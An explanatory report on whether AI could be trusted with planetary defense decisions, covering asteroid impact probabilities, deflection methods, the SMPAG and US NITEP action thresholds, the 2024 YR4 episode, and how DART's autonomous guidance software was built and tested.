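# Could advanced AI be trusted to run planetary defense decisions?

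## What does deciding to deflect an asteroid involve?

Planetary defense is the work of finding asteroids and comets that might hit Earth and, if necessary, deflecting them or breaking them up. Most of this work is astronomy. A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth. The European Space Agency (ESA)'s *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports 43,227 near-Earth asteroids and 125 near-Earth comets. Of these, 2,221 are on ESA's risk list, which includes every known object with an impact probability above zero. Nearly all of those probabilities are tiny, and nobody has yet had to deflect an asteroid or comet.

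An asteroid's danger depends mostly on its size. According to the *Reference Sheet* for a US planetary defense exercise in April 2024, an object 50 metres across can devastate a locality and hits about once every 1,000 years. One of 140 metres can devastate a region and hits about every 20,000 years, and one of a kilometre might cause a global catastrophe and hits about every 700,000 years. Astronomers have found most of the very large ones, but small ones are harder to find. *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense* (Chabot, Atchison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are about 230,000 objects of 50 metres and that half of them will remain undiscovered even after two big new surveys finish. The most likely emergency is therefore a fairly small asteroid that is discovered late.

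Deflecting an asteroid would take a series of decisions over several years, and an AI might be fit to make only some of them.

### From a moving dot to an impact probability

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a good recent example of how a threat is discovered. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes the process from the first night. A survey telescope in Chile photographed the asteroid on 27 December 2024, and the survey reported four measured positions about three hours later. Telescopes in Arizona, Japan and Australia added more, and one team found the asteroid in its own images from the day before. Twelve hours after discovery, the asteroid had an official name. The monitoring centres at ESA, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and in Italy then published a possible impact date of 22 December 2032.

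A single observation gives an asteroid's direction in the sky but not its distance, so astronomers calculate its orbit from many observations over time. Software looks for the orbit that best matches the observed positions, but many slightly different orbits fit almost as well. *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid* (Torbet, 2026) quotes an ESA specialist who calls them "a cloud of possible orbits". The impact probability is roughly the share of those orbits that end in a collision. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) simulated 10,000 possible orbits of 2024 YR4 to see whether it might hit the Moon. It hit in 410 of them, which gives an impact probability of 4.1%. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (2021) describes a newer NASA system that adds a hypothetical collision to the data as if it were another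 observation, then checks whether any orbit fits both the collision and the real observations.

The estimated probability of impact often rises before it falls, even for an asteroid that will miss. For 2024 YR4, it passed 1% in late January 2025 and peaked at about 3% in February. By 25 February, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 impact risk rises and falls* (2025) put it at 0.001%. ESA had explained during the rise that this was expected, because as observers narrow down where the asteroid will be, Earth fills a larger share of the shrinking region until it falls outside it.

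The asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, could still have hit the Moon after astronomers had ruled out an Earth impact. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the asteroid's predicted position along a line through the encounter region as −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A lunar impact required a position between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A bell curve with those figures puts about 4% of its area in that window, in line with the published odds. If new observations had halved the uncertainty without changing the best estimate, the probability would have risen to 6%. A second halving would have brought it back to about 4%, and a third would have cut it to below 0.2%.

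In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope cut the uncertainty by a factor of 32 and put the new best estimate about 28 standard deviations outside the window. If the estimate had landed in the middle of the window, the same observations would have raised the probability to about 93%. A rising impact probability is therefore weak evidence that an asteroid will hit. If the calculations are sound, about 97 in 100 asteroids with a 3% impact probability will miss.

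### Ways of moving an asteroid

A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that deflects an asteroid by hitting it. *Impact Deflection of Potentially Hazardous Asteroids Using Current Launch Vehicles* (Koenig and Chyba, 2007) gives a typical impact speed of 10 to 30 km/s. The impact transfers the spacecraft's momentum to the asteroid and throws rock off the surface, which adds to the push. The momentum enhancement factor, or beta, is the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought, and ejected rock raises it above 1. NASA's DART mission carried out the first full-scale test in 2022 (*Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense*, 2023).

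A gravity tractor is much gentler. A heavy spacecraft flies beside the asteroid for years, and its faint gravity pulls the asteroid onto a new path. The US National Academies judged that slow methods like this suit fewer than 10% of medium-size threats and usually need decades of warning. An ion beam spacecraft pushes the asteroid by pointing its engine exhaust at it for months or years.

A nuclear explosive device would go off close to the asteroid's surface and vaporise a layer of it, and the recoil would push the rest away. It is the option for very large objects, and for medium ones that astronomers find late. Ahrens and Harris estimated in 1992 that deflecting asteroids of 100 metres, 1 km and 10 km would take kilotons, megatons and gigatons respectively. A nuclear device could also break the asteroid up, which specialists call disruption. That helps only if the pieces are small and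 scattered. Treaties restrict nuclear explosions in space, and nobody has tried one on an asteroid. *Nuking An Asteroid on Short Notice Could Save Us* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a new study by the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology of two such scenarios.

### How hard a push, and how early

The size of the push depends heavily on when it comes. Take an asteroid on a circular orbit with speed v and period P, and speed it up slightly, by Δv, along its direction of motion. Its orbit grows by the fraction 2Δv/v. By Kepler's third law the time it takes to go round grows by one and a half times that fraction, or 3Δv/v. After one lap it is late by that fraction of P, which puts it a distance 3 × Δv × P behind where it would have been. The delay adds up lap after lap, so after a time t:

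shift ≈ 3 × speed change × time

Moving an asteroid by one Earth radius, about 6,400 km, takes a speed change of 0.7 cm/s if it is made ten years before the predicted impact, or about 7 cm/s if it is made one year before. For a rocky asteroid 140 metres across, with a density of 3 g/cm³, a spacecraft hitting at 10 km/s would need a mass of about three tonnes to produce the smaller change and nearly thirty tonnes to produce the larger, if the ejected rock adds no push.

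This back-of-envelope formula assumes a circular orbit, a push exactly along the direction of motion and no close pass by a planet between the push and the predicted impact. The one-Earth-radius shift is also a convention. Koenig and Chyba, whose general equation reduces to this one for a circular orbit, note that Earth's gravity widens the target to about 1.4 radii, while the angle at which the two paths usually cross makes the necessary shift smaller. *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (Lu, 2019) reports that some asteroids need a push ten times larger or smaller than is typical. The one-year figure is less reliable than the other because the delay has had little time to build up. *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* (2011) finds that when very little time is left, the push must be larger and the best direction for it changes.

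### Risk corridors and keyholes

Nobody knows where on Earth the asteroid would land until a late stage. The possible impact points form a risk corridor, a strip that can run across several countries. The strip is long and thin because astronomers usually know the plane of the orbit well but are much less sure how far along the orbit the asteroid will be.

A push along the asteroid's direction of motion changes when it arrives, and each point in the corridor corresponds to a different arrival time. A push that is too weak can therefore move the impact point along the corridor from one country to another. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin report in *Enabling planetary defense* (2026) that participants in legal discussions at the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), where space agencies plan possible responses, called such a shift of risk "extremely problematic" but accepted that some deflection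 attempts might cause it by accident.

A clean miss can also go wrong later. A keyhole is a small region of space near Earth; an asteroid that passes through it comes back to hit Earth on a later orbit. For the asteroid Apophis, *How selection and weighting of astrometric observations influence the impact probability* (2009) calculated that a hit in 2036 required passage through a keyhole about 4.6 km wide in April 2029. (It will not happen. Radar ruled out the last possible Apophis impacts in March 2021, according to ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026).)

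Keyholes can make deflection much easier, since moving an asteroid a few kilometres to miss a keyhole takes less force than moving it thousands to miss Earth. *Threat Mitigation*, a paper on the gravity tractor, estimated that deflecting Apophis before 2029 would have taken as little as one hundred-thousandth of the push needed afterwards. But a badly aimed strike could push an asteroid into a keyhole and set up a later impact. *Keyhole-Based Site Selection for Kinetic Impact Deflection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (Makadia, Chesley and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 of the 36 asteroids with the highest hazard ratings in April 2025 had more than one possible impact. The paper's method simulates hundreds of millions of strikes and maps which spots on the asteroid's surface are safest to hit.

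### The chain of decisions

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and agencies, issues the warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) works on plans for deflecting an asteroid. Neither can order a launch. There are about seven decisions between the first warning and impact, and they become irreversible in different ways.

| Decision | What it settles | When it stops being reversible |
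|---|---|---|
| Warn | Whether governments and the public hear of a threat | Forecasters can revise a warning at any time, but not its effects on the people who heard it |
| Plan | Which missions engineers study | Never, except that the time is gone |
| Send reconnaissance | Whether a spacecraft goes to look first | At launch for the money and the rocket; the asteroid stays as it was |
| Choose a method | Impactor, slow push or nuclear device | When too little time remains to build anything else |
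| Launch | Whether the deflector leaves Earth | Operators can still steer it away, but a replacement may not arrive in time |
| Steer | Where and when the deflector arrives | When it can no longer turn far enough to miss |
| Strike or abort | Whether the asteroid's path changes | At contact or detonation |

The last row doesn't describe slow pushes well. Operators can switch off an ion beam halfway, but the asteroid keeps whatever speed it has gained, and by then the impact point may have moved to a different country. Doing nothing also becomes irreversible once the last useful launch date passes.

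Reconnaissance before deflection has what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, but the delay means the asteroid needs a harder push. In the 2024 exercise, the imaginary asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting Earth and a diameter anywhere from 60 to 800 metres, which at a fixed density is a range of more than 2,000 to 1 in mass. The *Reference Sheet* estimates that a flyby would narrow the impact location to within about 100 km and the size to within about 10%, while a spacecraft that stayed alongside would narrow them to within 10 km and 1%. But a flyby craft typically takes three years to build, and Chabot and colleagues allow up to two and a half more for the trip. With ten years' warning, that could leave only four and a half years, by which point the necessary push would have doubled to 1.5 cm/s. Even this assumes a deflector is ready to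 strike as soon as the results come in.

### What "run the decisions" could mean

A machine could take on any of these decisions to a greater or lesser degree. Four delegation levels cover the range:

1. The machine calculates, and people do the rest.
2. It recommends a course of action.
3. It decides, unless a person vetoes the decision in time.
4. It decides and acts alone.

Someone who proposes that AI should "run" planetary defense decisions might mean any of these levels, for any row of the table. Level 1 is already routine for impact probabilities. The DART spacecraft steered itself into its target, so it operated at level 4, but only for steering. A system that chose a nuclear device and launched it unprompted would also be at level 4, but would otherwise have very little in common with DART.

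The rows also differ in how much practice they allow. Launching a deflector at a real threat and letting it strike are both one-shot decisions, meaning they are rare, irreversible and impossible to rehearse in full. Agencies can hold exercises and test hardware on harmless asteroids, but a real threat will have its own mass, shape and orbit. Chabot and colleagues repeat a saying from the field: "you don't pick the asteroid – the asteroid picks you." Warning is not a one-shot decision, because agencies get to practise it on real impacts. ESA's alert system for imminent impacts picks up a small incoming asteroid a few times a year, usually two to twelve hours ahead, and Torbet quotes the head of the agency's planetary defence office comparing it to "high-speed training".

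No space agency appears to have proposed giving the launch decision to an AI. A limited news search in December 2026 found no such plan. The closest thing to one is *The Deflector Selector* (2018), which uses machine learning to rank deflection technologies by how much they deserve development money. Its simulation assumes that humanity launches as soon as it discovers a threat, so it does not model the decision to launch. It is unclear even which people would make that decision. Kendal and colleagues observe that several countries have the relevant technology, but none has a clear mandate to use it.

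## What rules do NASA and its partners use?

The existing rules cover when to warn, when to start planning, and when officials should recommend a mission, but none requires anyone to launch a deflector. Space agencies agreed on thresholds for warning and planning through SMPAG in 2017. In January 2021, a US government working group added conditions for recommending reconnaissance and deflection missions. Several of these conditions are numerical, so a machine might be able to decide whether they are met.

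### The SMPAG criteria

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out three criteria, which the group's members accepted in Vienna in February 2017:

1. IAWN should warn of a predicted impact if its probability is above 1% and the object is larger than 10 metres.
2. Planning on the ground should begin if the probability is above 10%, the object is larger than 20 metres and the impact is less than 20 years away.
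3. SMPAG should start planning possible missions if the probability is above 1%, the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact is less than 50 years away.

The 1% threshold for warnings is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. SMPAG's members also wanted a figure that the public and governments could understand, and they noted that an alert would show IAWN was working. They chose 10 metres because most objects above that size could have some effect at ground level. The minimum size for ground preparation is low because the asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 did a surprising amount of damage for an object about 18 metres across. Ground preparation also requires a risk corridor, and SMPAG's members expected to have a usable one at an impact probability of around 10%.

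It makes sense to start planning a space mission at a 1% chance of impact and an evacuation only at 10%, because a spacecraft takes far longer to build than an evacuation takes to arrange. SMPAG says it looks so far ahead because several decades of warning would let agencies visit the asteroid before trying to move it, perhaps leaving a radio transponder there to track it precisely.

Size is the least certain of these numbers. A telescope measures brightness, and a small shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. Each criterion therefore has a substitute in absolute magnitude, a measure of intrinsic brightness in which lower numbers are brighter. The substitute for the 50-metre threshold is magnitude 26, which assumes a very dark object that reflects 3% of sunlight. An equally bright asteroid that reflected 20% would be only about 19 metres across. SMPAG's members chose the cautious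 assumption and accepted that they might start planning for an asteroid too small to need a mission.

### The American benchmarks

The SMPAG criteria cover only planning. The *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021), from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, sets out the conditions for recommending an actual mission. These conditions are named after NITEP, the working group that wrote them.

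Under the NITEP benchmark for reconnaissance, the United States should consider sending a spacecraft to look at any asteroid that meets SMPAG's third criterion, provided the mission can be completed before the impact. That probably requires more than three years, because the spacecraft takes time to build. The working group made the benchmark easy to meet because such a mission resembles the science missions that countries fly anyway, so it would be useful even if the asteroid turned out to be harmless. The cost would not be huge either. A 2019 study of a small spacecraft to visit Apophis estimated about $69 million, and NASA's much larger NEAR mission to the asteroid Eros cost $346 million in 2019 dollars.

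Deflection and disruption have to pass more tests. An asteroid must meet both of the threat benchmarks:

- the predicted impact is within 50 years;
- its probability is above 10%.

It must also meet all three feasibility benchmarks:

- preventing the impact is technically feasible;
- the mission is substantially more likely to lower the probability of impact than to raise it;
- waiting for a better prediction would substantially reduce the chance of success.

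And it must meet at least one of the two hazard benchmarks:

- the impact would probably kill about 100 or more people in the United States;
- it would probably cost the United States more than the mission.

The 50-year limit will rarely matter in practice. An asteroid that only just passes the 10% threshold has a nine in ten chance of missing Earth if left alone. A push could turn that miss into a hit, so the mission must be substantially more likely to help than to harm. The working group advises not recommending a mission if the odds are equal. The comparison covers only the overall probability of impact, so a mission that lowered that probability but shifted the remaining risk from one country to another would still pass.

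The benchmark on waiting is a rough test of option value. Further observations should eventually push the impact probability to zero or 100%, so the default is to keep observing. Officials should recommend acting on an uncertain prediction only if waiting would seriously reduce the mission's chances of success.

Both hazard benchmarks assume that the asteroid hits. The death toll excludes anyone who could evacuate in time. For the economic comparison, the National Science and Technology Council estimates that a prevention mission would cost $400 million to $800 million. A repeat of the Chelyabinsk explosion, which cost about $33 million, would therefore fall short of the economic benchmark. By comparison, California's 2018 wildfires cost about $28 billion. The working group expected three kinds of impact to qualify: an object of at least 50 metres over a populated part of the United States,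 one of at least 140 metres over North America, and one of at least 300 metres anywhere in the world.

A mission can pass these benchmarks even if it costs far more than the expected damage, which an ordinary cost-benefit test would not allow. Suppose a mission costs $800 million, the impact would do slightly more than $800 million of damage, and the probability of impact is just above 10%. The mission passes, although the expected damage is only about $80 million. The United States would be paying ten times the expected loss. That may well be sensible as protection against a disaster, but the benchmarks include no argument for it.

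The hazard benchmarks count only American lives and costs. For threats to other countries, the working group recommends only that the United States consult its partners before deciding anything. The group also put "the political, social, and legal considerations around deflection or disruption" outside its scope, so a nuclear device could meet every benchmark while its legality remained unsettled. If an asteroid meets all the benchmarks, the United States should "consider" a mission, but the benchmarks never require one.

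### Who does what in the United States

The U.S. Code's *Near-Earth object survey and policy with respect to threats posed* requires the White House science office to make one or more federal agencies responsible for protecting the country from near-Earth objects. The National Science and Technology Council recommends a fuller division of labour. The National Security Advisor would coordinate the overall response through the National Security Council. NASA would lead the search for asteroids and plan and carry out any space mission, with support from the Department of Defense. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, would help assess ways to prevent an impact. The State Department would deal with other countries, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would lead the response on the ground. Recommendations for missions would go to the President.

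The procedure for warnings is more settled. Under NASA's *Notification and Communications Regarding Potential Near-Earth Object Threats* (Policy Directive 8740.1, 2017), the agency's Planetary Defense Officer decides whether an asteroid warrants a formal notification. The officer must consider its size and either its probability of impact or how close it will come. The directive sets no probability threshold, which leaves the officer a lot of discretion. NASA's Administrator then informs the White House, and other notices go out in a fixed order of priority, starting with the National Security Council. Congress is notified after the White House has acknowledged the notice. The NITEP working group later clarified that NASA can alert other agencies without waiting for White House approval, which could matter if an impact were only hours away.

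The printed expiry date on the directive is January 2022, but NASA was still acting under it three years later.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense*, from April 2023, has six goals, ranging from better detection to regular emergency exercises. It does not change the benchmarks. Its only action on recommending missions is to improve the procedure and timeline for weighing their risks and benefits. It also asks NASA and the Department of Defense to begin defining how the government would authorise the military to use rapid-launch rockets against an asteroid, which was evidently still unsettled in 2023. It calls for continued study of when only a nuclear device would work and of the legal implications. NASA published its own strategy the same month. It set eight goals in response to the national strategy,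 according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

Policy seems not to have changed since. A House subcommittee held a hearing on NASA's strategy in May 2025. NASA's *National Policy and Planning* lists a study from January 2026, but its newest policies are the two strategies of April 2023, and it still lists the protocols of January 2021.

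### The rules in use: asteroid 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first real test of the warning system. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs what happened from interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails. The probabilities below are for an impact with Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | Monitoring centres find a possible impact |
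| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA's centre estimates a size of 40 to 90 metres |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA notifies the White House and other agencies |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first warning outside an exercise |
| About 5 February | 1.9% | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaks |
| 20 February | Below 1% | New observations shift the likely path away from Earth |
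| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA and IAWN report that there is no significant threat |

The first SMPAG criterion worked as intended. On 27 January, the three monitoring centres agreed that the probability of impact had passed 1%. The asteroid was also clearly larger than 10 metres, and the international warning went out two days later. NASA told other agencies by email that this was not an exercise.

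NASA chose not to publish a risk corridor, a map of the places that might be affected, because it thought the map would be misleading when the asteroid had about a 99% chance of missing all of them. An amateur scientist posted a fairly accurate corridor anyway. A newspaper then redrew that corridor incorrectly, adding several countries, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

The second criterion never came into play, because the probability stayed far below 10%.

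On the third, SMPAG did not follow its own rule. The impact was less than eight years away and its probability was above 1%. The asteroid's possible size ranged from 40 to 90 metres, so it could have been below the 50-metre threshold, but the working estimate in late January was about 60 metres, and the asteroid was much brighter than magnitude 26. SMPAG's members discussed it on 5 February and concluded that specific mission recommendations would be premature. They planned to reconsider around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view. Borzych explains that the thresholds are guidance and that both NASA and SMPAG expected to lose little time by waiting.

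They were right, and the probability fell below 1% about two weeks later. A program that applied the third criterion literally would have started the planning process in January. That mistake would have used little more than engineers' time, but it would also have signaled to the public that space agencies were preparing to act. Exercises had usually started planning at level 1 of the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10, but 2024 YR4 reached level 3 without setting off any formal planning. Borzych recommends changing the exercises to match the real response.

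The asteroid also met the American benchmark for reconnaissance, with more than enough time in theory, but no formal mission followed. NASA engineers calculated informally that a spacecraft could launch in December 2025 and arrive in February 2027, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said nobody could currently prepare one that quickly.

2024 YR4 did not meet the 10% threshold for deflection, so nobody had to apply the other tests. It would probably have passed the technical feasibility test. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found that for launches from late 2027 through most of 2028, an impactor of tens to hundreds of kilograms could shift the asteroid by 1,000 km by 2032. The calculation assumes a beta of 3. Shifting it by one Earth radius would take about six times the mass, which existing rockets could still launch.

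The benchmark on waiting could have been much harder. After spring 2025 the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground, and it would not come back into view until 2028. If the impact probability had still been 12% when it faded, waiting until 2028 would have left about four years to build and launch a deflector and reach the asteroid, while acting in 2025 would have meant committing hundreds of millions of dollars to deflecting something that would probably miss. For cases like this, where a large object has an impact probability of 10% or more, Barbee advised continuing to work on spacecraft that could both inspect and deflect an asteroid.

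In March 2025, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the estimate of the asteroid's size to 60 metres, give or take 7. By June its chance of hitting the Moon had risen to 4.3%, and stayed there until Webb observations ruled out that impact too. NASA (2026) expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km above the lunar surface. According to de Wit and colleagues, the Webb observations settled the question two years before astronomers could have tried with ground-based telescopes.

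The chance of a lunar impact was therefore higher than the chance of an Earth impact had ever been, but it triggered none of the thresholds because they apply only to Earth. Borzych notes that neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defense office is instructed to monitor lunar impacts. Yet an impact on the Moon could have affected satellites around Earth and people working on the lunar surface. Astronomers tracked the asteroid because they thought it mattered, whereas software that only checked the written rules would have stopped tracking it in February 2025.

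### Which conditions software can check

Almost every condition has a part that software can calculate and a part that it can't.

| Condition | What software can calculate | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Impact within 50 years | The date | Almost nothing |
| Probability above 1% or 10% | The probability | Which observations to trust |
| Larger than 50 metres | A range of likely sizes | Which part of the range to act on |
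| Enough time for reconnaissance | Launch dates and flight times | How fast engineers could really build the spacecraft |
| Prevention is feasible | The necessary push, and which rockets could deliver it | Whether to count untested hardware |
| The mission is more likely to help than harm | The odds of each | How much more likely is "substantially" |
| Waiting would reduce the chance of success | How quickly the chance falls | How large a fall is "substantial" |
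| About 100 US deaths | How many people live in the danger zone | How many of them would leave in time |
| US losses above the mission's cost | Damage to buildings and infrastructure | Which losses to count |

Even the probability depends partly on expert judgement. Shortly before the warning, NASA's centre put it at 0.5%, ESA's at 0.99% and the Italian centre at 0.89%. At the peak, the three estimates were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. If the threshold had been 2.5%, only two of the three would have crossed it. The centres use different methods and treat the data differently. Analysts threw out some observations because the observers had used old star catalogues, and gave others less weight because they came without error estimates. Still, this judgement is technical, and software could probably take over much of it.

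Damage estimates already come largely from computer models. NASA's Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk model simulates millions of possible impacts and estimates how many people each would affect. According to the National Science and Technology Council, a risk assessment takes half a day to three days, and the most detailed simulations of a ground or water impact take up to eight weeks. Both are fast enough if the asteroid is years away.

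Software can also provide much of the analysis needed to decide whether to wait. In mid-January 2025 Davide Farnocchia, who calculates asteroid orbits for NASA, simulated how future observations might change the impact probability of 2024 YR4. He found a 70% chance that the probability would rise above 1%, and it did. The same kind of simulation could estimate how much astronomers would learn by a given date, and a mission designer could compare that with the launch opportunities missed by waiting. The result might be, for example, that waiting a year would cut the chance of success from 90% to 75%. Whether that is a substantial reduction depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

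Governments could settle some of this in advance by replacing "substantially" with a number, and software could then check that condition too. But the third SMPAG criterion was already entirely numerical, and SMPAG still decided to wait.

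## What did DART test, and what did it leave untested?

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was the first mission to deflect an asteroid, and software steered the spacecraft for its last four hours. On 26 September 2022, the 579 kg spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 km/s. Dimorphos is about 151 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither is a threat to Earth.

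DART is the best evidence so far on whether people can trust a machine to carry out an irreversible act in space. It tested the spacecraft's steering thoroughly and provided useful evidence about the physics of deflection. It did not test whether a machine could decide to strike, because people had made that decision before launch.

### How the software steered

DART had to steer itself because signals from Earth took too long to arrive. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the software that steered it. *SMART Nav*, Rehm's account from the laboratory, gives a delay of 1.5 minutes between sending a command and learning that the spacecraft had carried it out. DART covered about 550 km in that time.

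People did navigate for most of the journey. According to *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense*, DART's camera first picked up Didymos 61 days before impact, and from 30 days before impact it took pictures every five hours for a navigation team on Earth. The SMART Nav software took control four hours and five minutes before impact. Rehm and Richman, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in *DART Guidance & Control, System Performance, and Challenges*, describe the steps it went through about once a second:

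1. The camera photographed a patch of sky 0.29 degrees wide.
2. The software ignored every pixel below a set brightness and grouped the remaining bright pixels into blobs.
3. It calculated the centroid of each blob, meaning the middle of its light.
4. It picked out the smaller of the two asteroids.
5. It combined the asteroid's position in the picture with readings from a star tracker, an instrument that shows which way the spacecraft is pointing. This gave the asteroid's direction relative to the stars.
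6. From changes in that direction, it predicted how far the spacecraft would miss by if it stayed on course.
7. It calculated whether to correct the course now or later, given the predicted miss, the uncertainty of that prediction, the remaining propellant and the time left. If a correction was due, it sent a command to the thrusters.

The sixth step relies on an old rule from navigation at sea. If another ship stays in the same direction while it gets closer, the two will collide. If the direction slowly swings, they will miss, and for a spacecraft at constant speed:

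predicted miss ≈ closing speed × (time left)² × rate of swing

The speed change needed to correct a miss is the miss distance divided by the time left. To correct a miss of 1 km, DART needed a change of 33 cm/s with 50 minutes to go, but 6.6 m/s with two and a half minutes to go. Its thrusters could accelerate it at only about one ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. Correcting early took less fuel, but the correction might be wrong because DART had less information about where to aim. If it waited too long for better information, its thrusters might be too weak to correct the miss in time.

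The table shows how quickly this changed. The distances and pixel sizes follow from DART's speed and final pictures. The sideways shifts are those the thrusters would produce by firing continuously until impact.

| Time before impact | Distance | Width of one pixel at the asteroid | Sideways shift still possible | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h 5 min | 90,000 km | 440 m | 106 km | SMART Nav takes control |
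| 73 min | 27,000 km | 130 m | 9 km | It first detects Dimorphos |
| 50 min | 18,000 km | 90 m | 4 km | It starts steering towards Dimorphos |
| 30 min | 11,000 km | 54 m | 1.6 km | The team can no longer take over |
| 2.5 min | 930 km | 5 m | 11 m | Steering stops, to keep the last pictures sharp |
| 1.8 s | 11 km | 5.5 cm | 2 mm | The camera takes its last full picture |

Dimorphos was barely more than one pixel wide when SMART Nav first detected it. Until then, the software was aiming at Didymos, as its designers intended.

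SMART Nav was conventional guidance software. Engineers wrote its steps and adjusted its settings, and it ran on a processor about as powerful as the original PlayStation's. Michelle Chen, who led the work, contrasts it with most spacecraft software, which has a preplanned response to each sensor reading. Nobody scripted DART's individual burns, but the goal was fixed, and the software could only nudge the spacecraft sideways. A learned, general-purpose AI system that chose between possible missions would have far more ways to go wrong.

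Rehm reports that the team could take back control from SMART Nav until about half an hour before impact. SMART Nav therefore worked under a human veto for about three and a half hours and on its own for only the last thirty minutes, and there was no backup plan if it missed.

### How engineers came to trust it

Nobody knew in advance what Dimorphos looked like. The first pictures to show the two asteroids as more than dots came less than two hours before impact, so the engineers had to prepare for almost any shape. They built a simulator that generated the images DART's camera would see and combined it with the flight software. Then they ran Monte Carlo tests, which repeat a simulation many times under varied conditions. The simulated asteroids varied in how shiny they were, and their shapes included potatoes, dog bones and a rubber duck.

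Early on, the simulated spacecraft often missed. Peter Ericksen, who worked on the simulations, told Rehm that usually either every run hit or every run missed, whatever the asteroid looked like. That suggests the problem was usually in the spacecraft's system, not the asteroids' odd shapes. In one kind of failure, a mistake about the camera's orientation sent the spacecraft in exactly the wrong direction. In another, a shadow across Didymos made it look like two objects, and the software chose the wrong one. The engineers also had to allow for a possible undiscovered third asteroid in the Didymos system.

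Before launch, Ericksen estimated that the team had simulated the final approach between 10,000 and 20,000 times. They usually ran about 300 simulations in a batch, and a fully detailed one could take 12 hours.

Those runs were only as reliable as the simulator, so the team checked it against real hardware and then against the spacecraft in flight. After each flight test, the engineers corrected the simulator to match what the spacecraft had done, reran the Monte Carlo tests, and changed the software's settings if necessary before the next flight test (Chen, Jensenius and Ericksen, 2023, *NASA's DART SMART Nav*).

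The DART team partly rehearsed the approach using Jupiter and its moons. The spacecraft took more than 5,000 pictures of them, and the team ran the SMART Nav algorithms as the moon Europa came out from behind Jupiter, much as Dimorphos would emerge from behind Didymos. This tested the algorithms on images of real objects, taken with the camera DART would use at Didymos. But the spacecraft wasn't trying to hit Europa, so the rehearsal tested only the first part of the chain.

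The most useful discovery came from tests of the star tracker. Richman and colleagues report that the team took more than 100,000 pictures in seven tests and found that the camera and the star tracker were drifting out of alignment. The engineers first blamed temperature changes from the spacecraft turning different sides to the Sun. But when they waited for the temperature to settle, the alignment still wobbled every 30 minutes. The cause was a heater on a nearby panel, which was switching on and off on the same cycle. As the panel warmed, it expanded and slightly warped the structure that held the two instruments.

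A tiny wobble mattered because SMART Nav relied on small changes in the asteroid's direction as seen from the spacecraft. If the spacecraft had been on course to miss the centre of Dimorphos by 75 metres, about the asteroid's radius, that direction would have changed by only about a seventh of a pixel between 60 and 50 minutes before impact. If the camera had shifted by that much relative to the star tracker, the software would have calculated a false miss or overlooked a real one.

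The team fixed this by changing the spacecraft's software to switch the heater on and off much faster. The panel no longer had time to warm up and cool down as much, so the alignment became stable. Richman and colleagues compared simulated strikes with and without a stable alignment, and report that performance was much better with it.

In this case the problem came from a heater that had no role in steering, not from the guidance software. Engineers could have checked every line of that software without finding the problem. They found it because they could fly the actual spacecraft for months before it had to work. A deflector launched in a hurry at a real threat might have much less time for such testing.

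### Where DART hit

DART hit Dimorphos 1.73 metres from the centre of its sunlit area, as Chen, Jensenius and colleagues report in *NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav*. The impact point was about 25 metres from the centre of the asteroid itself, a third of the way to the edge.

The difference arose because the software was meant to target the centre of the asteroid's whole outline but could only calculate the centre of the light reflected from it. Sunlight was coming from the side, so the calculated point was slightly off the intended one, though the spacecraft hit it almost perfectly. The error did no harm, because a strike 25 metres off centre still transferred nearly as much momentum as possible. Such an error could matter more in a real deflection if only certain spots on the surface could be hit without sending the asteroid through a keyhole.

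In the last few minutes of the approach, shadows on the rough surface of Dimorphos broke its image into several blobs, and the software began tracking extra objects. As a safeguard, the software would accept a blob as the target only within a limited area of the picture, and DART stayed on course.

Chen and colleagues compared the flight with the simulations. DART didn't fire its thrusters to steer until it had locked on to Dimorphos, as in about 14% of the simulated runs. It then fired them for 28 minutes and 48 seconds in total, including a first burn of more than ten minutes. The predicted miss distance stayed within the simulated range throughout. This agreement is better evidence that the software works than the hit alone, since one hit could be luck.

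### What the impact did to the orbit

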